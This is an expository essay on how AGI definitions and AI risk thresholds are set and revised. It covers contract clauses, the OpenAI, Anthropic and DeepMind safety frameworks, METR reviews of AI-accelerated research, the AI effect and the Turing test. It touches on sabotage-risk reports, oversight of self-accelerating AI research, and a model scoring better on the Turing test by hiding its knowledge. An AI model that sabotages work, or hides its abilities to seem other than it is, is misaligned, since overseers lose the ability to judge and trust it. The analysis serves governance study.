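Contracts have also changed the criterion for AGI. Microsoft's early investments gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had been reached. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. OpenAI was losing money at the time, so the new criterion put AGI further away, to Microsoft's advantage. It also changed what was being measured, because profit depends on prices and competition as well as ability. If two companies had equally capable models and one gave its model away, only the other might meet the criterion.

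The October 2025 revision of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI changed who judges whether AGI has been reached, since a panel of experts must now verify any declaration. It also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models built after AGI, so less depends on the declaration.

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the change covers official documents and communications. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly everything, which is the top general level on DeepMind's ladder. In federal usage, the term now also covers existing AI systems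 such as spam filters.

No agency tested anything before the change, and the order left the existing legal definitions of AI as they were, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. A 2020 federal law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, and doesn't require it to exceed human ability. The same systems therefore fall under the same rules with a new name. This could change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. President Trump calls the new term "much more accurate". In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old term.

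### Definitions that independent judges can apply

If a definition is going to trigger a contract or a law, people with no stake in the outcome need to be able to apply it and agree. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes five criteria for judging whether a definition of AGI is fit for that job:

- **Testability:** competent judges could agree on whether a system meets the definition.
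- **Generality:** the definition requires breadth across different domains, fixed before anyone sees a system's results.
- **Autonomy:** the definition states whether a system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Reference standard:** it names the comparison group or threshold precisely.
- **Stability:** the same rule gives comparable verdicts over time, and changes don't apply to results already known.

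Each gets a grade of low, partial or high. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones applied the criteria to five families of definition, using a leading example of each:

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
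| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | high | high | partial | high | partial |

Some of these grades are debatable. Chollet's approach gets "high" for testability because the ARC tests are concrete. Judges could use them to agree that a system falls short of AGI, but no score certifies that a system has reached it. ARC Prize itself warns that reaching the top score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

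Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to an invented claim, modelled on public debate, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family of definitions based on task performance could certify the claim, and only if judges accepted the choice of tasks. The claim fails under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also uses a well-educated adult as its standard but requires a match across all ten abilities. It failed Chollet's standard because of low scores in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, but the best entries of 2026 scored far higher, so that part of the analysis quickly became dated.

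The $100 billion clause is a harder test of the criteria, since lawyers wrote it to decide something. Aguilera Briones audits contract triggers without scoring them, but the criteria are easy enough to apply. The clause's reference standard is precise, so that grade is high. Stability is also high, because a dollar amount keeps its meaning apart from inflation. Testability is partial, because accountants can measure profits but have to guess what a system "could" earn. Generality is low, since one popular product might bring in all the money, and autonomy is low because the reported wording doesn't mention it. If we count low as 0, partial as 1 and high as 2, the clause gets 5 points out of 10, the same as OpenAI's charter. This case supports Aguilera Briones's refusal to add up the grades, because the total hides that the clause is precise about profit, which is the wrong thing to measure.

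According to the audit, the October 2025 panel is a clear improvement on a verdict by OpenAI's own board, but when the companies announced the panel, they did not publish the definition it would apply. The framework is also limited because Aguilera Briones assigned every grade alone. Nobody will know whether independent judges can agree even about the criteria until several of them grade the same definitions separately and compare results.

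## Revised risk levels in developers' safety frameworks

Risk levels have more practical consequences than DeepMind's generality scale, where a model that drops a level loses little more than a label. In their safety frameworks, AI developers promise to restrict access, tighten security or hold back a release once a model becomes dangerous enough in some specific way. The company that makes the promise also defines the level, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has reached it.

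A company can reduce its duties by making a risk level harder to reach, which lowers the ratings of models near the cut-off. It can also keep the level the same and promise less for models that reach it, which leaves the ratings unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic have each done some of both, though not every revision reduced their duties.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, once without safeguards and once with them. It would release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower. In late 2024, OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion and CBRN weapons, and low for cybersecurity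 and model autonomy.

OpenAI replaced this scheme on 15 April 2025 with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company dropped the persuasion category, where its recent models had already reached medium, and stopped separating low from medium, leaving only the High and Critical levels.

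OpenAI did not re-rate o1 under the new scheme. The model's system card, the safety report published with it, still lists the old ratings. The new scheme has no rating for persuasion, where o1 was rated medium, and o1's medium rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would count as "below High", as would a low one. Neither change affected what OpenAI had to do, since neither a low nor a medium rating had blocked a release. But merging low and medium removed an early sign of rising risk. During 2024, OpenAI's rating for biological weapons rose from low with GPT-4o to medium with o1, and the new scale would have shown no change.

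According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, whereas its earlier limit was medium. Part of that difference is only terminology. The old limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, while High in the new version describes what the model can do without them. A model rated high without safeguards and medium with them could be released under both versions. The real change is a looser standard for safeguards. The 2023 version required them to reduce the model's risk to a named level, while the 2025 version requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* mainly objects that nobody can tell how much assurance the new standard requires. Fortune adds that OpenAI would even consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one, which makes OpenAI's duty depend on its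 competitors' behaviour.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion caused the sharpest argument. In the 2023 version, a model was rated Critical for persuasion if its content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their interests. The 2025 version has no persuasion threshold. OpenAI said that the framework covers only severe harms and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It planned instead to restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and to watch for violations.

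Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of AI companies' safety documents, found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but thinks that this doesn't excuse OpenAI. OpenAI's reason works well for the lower levels, since a model that writes as persuasively as an ordinary newspaper columnist isn't a catastrophe, but it works badly for the top one. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could surely cause severe harm, and terms of service would do nothing about a stolen copy.

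The change made no practical difference to o1, which OpenAI had already released. It matters for later models because a High rating for persuasion would have blocked a release under the 2023 rule, and OpenAI no longer has to rate persuasion. OpenAI released the public version of o3 the day after the revision and rated it below High in all three remaining categories.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

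### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has revised its policy more often. These are the versions that changed a threshold or what it triggers, with a model that Anthropic released close to each date:

| Version | Date | Main change | Model released close to that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint; AI research threshold added | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
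| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two; second weapons threshold added | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks earlier |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Claude Sonnet 4.6, a week earlier (Claude Opus 4.6, 19 days earlier) |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified | Claude Mythos Preview, five days later |
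| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | Claude Mythos 5, two weeks later |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed | Claude Mythos 5, four weeks earlier |

The closeness of some revision dates to model releases is weak evidence that the two are connected. The major models of 2026 came out about two months apart, so a random date has roughly a one-in-four chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. Two of that year's five revisions fell in that window, which is about what chance would produce. The content of each change is better evidence.

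The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the safety levels of biology laboratories. A model was ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities. Version 2.0 applied the levels to sets of safeguards instead of models. It also turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint, which triggers more testing but no extra safeguards. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company no longer believed such abilities called for ASL-3. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated to have a 12-hour time horizon, would almost certainly be ASL-3 for autonomy under the 2023 wording but isn't under the later one. By then Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 safeguards because of biological risks.

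Version 2.1 set a lower AI research threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to argue in writing that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold.

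The duty remains in a broader form, although the change could look like removing a threshold just before a model crosses it. The current policy requires a similar argument about any AI system that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. These conditions are probably easier to meet than the old threshold, since a model can be capable of sabotage without being able to do all of a junior researcher's job. Anthropic had also promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

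The threshold for the most dangerous weapons moved in the other direction. In 2025 it applied to models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Since version 3.3 it has applied to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model that doubled the speed of a state's existing specialists but couldn't replace any of them could meet the 2025 wording and miss the newer one. Anthropic revised the threshold because it considered the new wording a better measure of the danger. Two weeks after adopting it, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, which would have been harder to conclude under the 2025 wording.

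The safeguards tied to the threshold also changed. In 2025, reaching it called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. The policy includes much stronger security, enough to stop well-resourced attackers, only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

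In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises that a company won't keep. The second point is a fair defence of the rewrite as a statement of intentions. However, under the rewrite, finding that a model has crossed a threshold in 2026 obliges Anthropic to do less than the same finding would have in 2025.

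### What has to double

The upper AI research threshold, dramatic acceleration, has caused the most trouble. Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean AI that doubles researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified that AI's overall capabilities must improve at twice the baseline rate, with "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years".

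These readings differ widely. In Anthropic's example, baseline progress is ninefold a year, from 3 times more computing power and 3 times better algorithms. Doubling the rate means 81-fold a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three times the old rate because 27 is 3³. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026) assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. To triple that rate, researchers would have to get nine times as much done. Under the same assumption, doubling their productivity speeds up overall progress by only about 20%.

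The clarification therefore moved the threshold much further away for anyone who had thought it referred to researchers' productivity. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models sped up their work about 12-fold. On the productivity reading, Anthropic's models would have crossed the threshold long before reaching that speed-up. Anthropic said that it clarified the text because readers had found it ambiguous, and that it had always meant overall progress. The phrase "AI progress" in version 3.0 supports this, since it refers more naturally to what AI can do than to researchers' productivity.

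Even the clearer version depends heavily on how the trend is drawn. Anthropic tracks its models with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the index rose 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend starts at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it starts at Opus 4.6. The cut-off is 2, so the same scores can fall above or below it depending on the starting point. The higher figure rests mostly on a jump between two models released two months apart, and Anthropic did not count Mythos Preview as having crossed the cut-off.

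Version 3.4 also clarified whether the threshold covers AI that only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5 because the easy ideas had run out, but AI help kept it at 10. AI has then doubled progress compared with a world without it, but the observed pace hasn't increased. Anthropic decided that this case does not meet the threshold, because it wants to detect research that accelerates itself. That reason does not depend on any one model. Still, a company whose AI does half the research has an oversight problem even at constant speed, and the narrower threshold doesn't cover it.

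### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its Critical Capability Levels mark the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and lower alert thresholds are meant to warn testers before a model reaches those levels. The February 2025 version dropped a separate level for autonomy and added an approach to deceptive models. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

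OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier. A very persuasive model could therefore reach a risk level under Google's framework but have no rating for persuasion under OpenAI's.

### Precautionary rating

Companies sometimes give a model a precautionary rating, treating it as having reached a level because their tests can't rule that out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training make biological weapons.

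Suppose the cut-off for a risk level is 60 on some test, and a model scores 55 with a margin of error of 10 points either way. Its true score could be between 45 and 65, so the test can't establish whether the model has reached the level. Under a precautionary rule, the company applies that level's safeguards anyway. If a better test then gives 55 with a margin of 4, the company can rule the level out and lower the rating, even though the model hasn't changed. The company would find it much harder to take back a finding that the model had reached the level.

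A precautionary rating therefore depends partly on the tests. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities because its tasks were not hard enough. Tests that are too easy to find a model's limits push precautionary ratings up, which gives developers a reason to build harder ones. For the same reason, reporters shouldn't take such a rating as proof of what a model can do.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI rated Astra, a model it had not yet released, Critical for cybersecurity. Its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given a general goal. This wording is practically the same as in 2023, so a revised definition can't explain the higher rating.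 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level based on preliminary tests and expert opinion.

The framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development too. After the rating, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

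Companies don't always apply the precautionary rule. When Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the biology threshold, it acted as if the model had. It also had doubts about Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold, but concluded that the model had not crossed it and published the sabotage report anyway. The second approach can protect the public just as well if the company performs every duty that the level would trigger. But outsiders then have to check each duty, because they can't infer from the rating which ones the company has taken on.

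### The decisions of autumn 2026

By autumn, Anthropic had become less certain in its judgments about weapons. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Fable 5.1 had not crossed the biology threshold, and it kept the previous model's safeguards. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

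The AI research threshold was closer still. METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier case in May and raised basic objections. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but only because of later evidence. Anthropic's argument relied on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the report as conceding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so the public statement was accurate but misleading.

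METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, argued on 6 November that the threshold had been crossed by October, even under version 3.4's definition.

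Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its conclusions about risk but little of the evidence behind them, so outsiders can't check those conclusions.

METR's shorter tests of individual models don't answer the question either, although companies cite them. Anthropic described METR's findings on Fable 5.1 as consistent with its own assessment. But later in September, METR (2026) wrote that its work on Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The policy has two routes to the threshold, full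 automation and acceleration, and the dispute is about acceleration.

On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors in an amended prospectus that the threshold had been met, "based on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. Counting expected doublings is reasonable because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark acts late.

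This statement concerned future models and was not a finding or a precautionary rating of an existing one, and it is unclear which duties follow from it. The policy ties some of its firmest commitments to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. They include an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model, and a delay in development if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 isn't such a model. The company told investors that it was still working out the implications. As Zinner points out, it didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders have no forecast to check against what happens.

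## The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. People rarely write down what they counted as intelligence before, so it is easy to accuse someone of moving the standard but hard to prove it. When a company changes a risk level, by contrast, it usually leaves a record with a date and a version number.

Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI research, that whenever somebody worked out how to make a computer do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'." The computer scientist Larry Tesler had expressed the same idea around 1970. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularized it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines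 haven't done yet."

The version in Hofstadter's book is about what people call "AI". People stopped using that label for text scanners once they worked well, but few had ever thought that a scanner was intelligent. Tesler's own version is about whether an ability counts as intelligence, so it is the one that affects ratings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested a cause in a 2002 interview with Wired: "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical." On this account, people downgrade an ability to just a computation because they now understand how the machine does it.

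Complaints about the AI effect usually combine a psychological claim, that people value an ability less because a machine has acquired it, with a logical claim, that they are wrong to do so. Either can be true without the other. For example, a chess player might call chess mechanical out of wounded pride and still be right.

### What experiments show about the psychology

The best-known experiments are by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford. As Simmons (2023) recounts in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, they got the idea when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players and conversations about it kept turning to what AI still couldn't do. Social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others, offers one explanation. If AI serves as the contrasting group, people should put more weight on the traits it lacks and less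 on the traits it shares.

The researchers listed 20 human attributes. Ten were "shared" with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten were "distinctive", such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article either on advances in AI or on the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rated how essential each human attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than those who read about trees.

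The project had five studies and 5,111 participants. The later experiments tested other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Mentioning that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

Santoro and Monin confirmed only half of the prediction, however. People who had read about AI did not rate the shared traits as any less essential. The unconfirmed half is the one that matters for the AI effect, which McCorduck and Tesler described as people devaluing what machines can do. An experiment with 400 people in each group detects a difference of 0.2 standard deviations about 80% of the time, so the main study could have missed a slightly smaller drop. A large drop is unlikely, because the later experiments didn't find one either.

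People might still devalue the shared traits in relative terms. Suppose logic scores 5.5 on a seven-point scale and humour 5.0, and reading about AI lifts humour to 5.3. Logic's score hasn't changed, but its lead has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2. Someone who had to name the single most human trait would be more likely than before to choose humour.

The experiments also measured what people think is essential to being human, not what they think takes intelligence. Feeling love is one of the distinctive traits, for example, but few people would use it to measure intelligence. A direct test of the AI effect would have people rate how much intelligence an ability requires, show half of them a machine that has it, and have everyone rate it again. Participants also answered right after reading a short text, and the experiments predate ChatGPT. Chatbots now tell jokes and seem to have personalities, so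 some of the traits would probably no longer count as distinctive in the original survey.

A later paper, *AI-induced dehumanization*, reports an effect in the opposite direction. When AI seems to have social and emotional skills, people credit it with a humanlike mind and then judge real people, particularly employees, as less human. The contrast Santoro and Monin expected appeared when the AI's abilities were unlike people's. How people react to AI evidently depends on which abilities they notice. The evidence that they devalue what machines can do is still mostly historical.

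### Chess and what a machine's success proves

Chess is the standard historical example. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) says people once saw it as a quintessential exercise of pure human intellect. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might refuse to play because it was bored and wanted to discuss poetry.

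In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it lost the match. Hofstadter told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He meant that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings, and he didn't think less of Kasparov. He said this 15 months before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match.

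This looks like a perfect case of the AI effect, and whether it was a mistake depends on the following argument:

1. Anything that can do X is intelligent.
2. This machine can do X.
3. Therefore, this machine is intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so someone who accepts that the machine can do X but denies that it is intelligent has to give up the first premise. People who complain of the AI effect often treat this as an excuse, but giving up the premise is sound if there is a reason to doubt the machine's intelligence other than its being a machine. There were plenty of such reasons to doubt Deep Blue's intelligence. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't have played draughts without new programming. Hofstadter's guess implied a prediction about what else a champion program would be able to do, and Deep Blue showed that the prediction was wrong.

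What we should conclude from a machine's success depends heavily on our other evidence about the machine. Suppose we are 80% sure that X requires intelligence, and our other evidence gives the machine a 1% chance of being intelligent. If the machine does X, this rules out the most likely combination, that X requires intelligence and the machine has none. If the two questions are independent and the success was equally likely under every remaining combination, the chance that X requires intelligence falls to about 4%, while the chance that the machine is intelligent rises only to about 5%. If our other evidence had instead given the machine a 50% chance of being intelligent, the same success would raise that chance to 83% and lower the chance that X requires intelligence only to 67%.

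A test can therefore be good evidence of intelligence in people and poor evidence in machines, as Chollet argued about chess. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. People who do well on it tend to have high fluid intelligence, but we can easily imagine a program that solves every such puzzle and can do nothing else.

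The argument goes wrong when someone denies that the machine is intelligent only because X doesn't require intelligence, and thinks X doesn't require intelligence only because the machine can do it. Someone who reasons this way about every ability has turned Tesler's joke into a definition under which no machine could ever count as intelligent.

People can also go wrong by judging abilities one at a time. A narrow program could probably master any single skill by a shortcut, as Deep Blue did with chess, but that doesn't mean one system with hundreds of different skills learned them all by unrelated shortcuts. Its breadth is evidence against this. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* adds that people also have uneven abilities and sometimes succeed through rote memory or loose association, but that we tend to judge machines far more harshly for it.

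### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange text messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. If judges can't reliably identify the person, the machine passes. Turing suggested that we would then have no reason to call the person intelligent but not the machine.

Philosophers objected to the Turing test long before any system passed it. In 1964 Keith Gunderson described a game in which something behind a wall steps on the judge's foot. A box of rocks with the right trigger could play it as well as a person, but that wouldn't show what else the box can do. John Searle argued in 1980 that someone who followed rules for manipulating Chinese characters could give good answers in Chinese without understanding a word. A year later Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation, which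 would pass and be no more intelligent than a toaster. Robert French argued in 1990 that the test was instead too hard, because only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass it. Failing would therefore be little evidence that a system lacked intelligence.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and then chose which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games. Some models got only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human. Others got a "persona" prompt as well, which told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the person:

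| System | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate of 50% could mean that the judges were guessing. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and the judges usually recognized it as a machine. When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, judges picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the people it competed against.

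Whether the models passed with the minimal prompt depends on the pass mark. Jones and Bergen required a win rate not significantly below 50%, and neither model met this among the students. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Overall, the judges identified the person in 64% of the games against GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt and 62% against Llama, so both models fulfilled his prediction.

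After finding that a machine had passed the Turing test, Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. Their data support this conclusion regardless of which system passed, though it could also reflect the AI effect. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a simple rule-based program about sixty years older, so the test failed to detect a very large difference in ability. A persona prompt that described GPT-4.5 as lacking "expansive world knowledge" doubled its win rate. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. A player's lack of knowledge was one of the better clues that it was human, so a model can do better on the test by hiding what it knows.

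Turing partly foresaw this, since he expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. But he also imagined judges asking about chess and sums, and Jones and Bergen suggest that judges now see social skill as harder to imitate because computers have become so good at logic. If so, the test builds in a version of the AI effect. A fluent answer to a hard question would have looked human in 1950 but looks like a machine's now, so judges could reach a different verdict on the same transcript.

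Jones and Bergen reject the claim that the models passed only by superficial tricks, because a machine has to seem more human than a real person who is trying to win. Passing this test is good evidence that GPT-4.5 imitates people very well. Someone who accepts Block's argument can agree and still deny that such imitation proves intelligence.

The result has since held up in another language, though in a small sample. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 games in Finnish, a language the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. The judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the results are also compatible with judges being right two-thirds of the time.

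The charge of moving the goalposts doesn't apply to the critics who made the old objections, or to anyone who already agreed with them. It could apply to someone who treated the Turing test as the standard for machine intelligence until 2025 and then dropped it, because Block's argument had been available for 44 years. The change may still be an improvement, but the timing suggests that the result prompted it.

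### Mathematics after AI solved famous problems

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). It accepts that language models can solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. The medallists worry that AI companies will produce results faster than anyone can learn from them.

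The timing of the declaration invites suspicion. It grew out of a week of discussion among the signatories, and Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. Three months earlier, Harris (2026) had written in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the field's primary goal is to expand human understanding, but that paper was also a response to AI.

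William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, made the same argument in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, as Sanderson (2026) recalls in *If math is more than proof*. Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* and calls proofs the residue of mathematical work instead of its product.

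Thurston applied the standard to himself. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly that others left the field, partly because people said he was cleaning it out. He came to think this had done little for anyone's understanding, and he later put more effort into giving other mathematicians the background they needed. The medallists' fear that fast results could "destroy fertile ground" is close to what Thurston said had happened around his own work, which is good evidence that the standard isn't an excuse invented for machines.

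Computers had some influence on the 1994 essay, though. Thurston discussed the four-colour theorem, which two mathematicians had proved in 1976 by having a computer check a huge number of cases. He thought the controversy over the proof showed that people wanted understanding as well as certainty. But people had designed that proof, so it gave mathematicians much less reason to feel threatened.

Not all mathematicians shared Thurston's view. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, places mathematicians on a spectrum, as he had in an essay a quarter of a century earlier. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others want understanding and value problems as a means to it. He counts himself among those whose temperament the declaration seems to call wrong, and for whom solving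 problems was not merely a proxy for understanding.

The profession's rewards also favoured results. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the aim but points out that departments count papers and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Sanderson gives the example of Gowers, who spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a book of expert explanations, and said that winning the medal had made him feel freer to take on such work.

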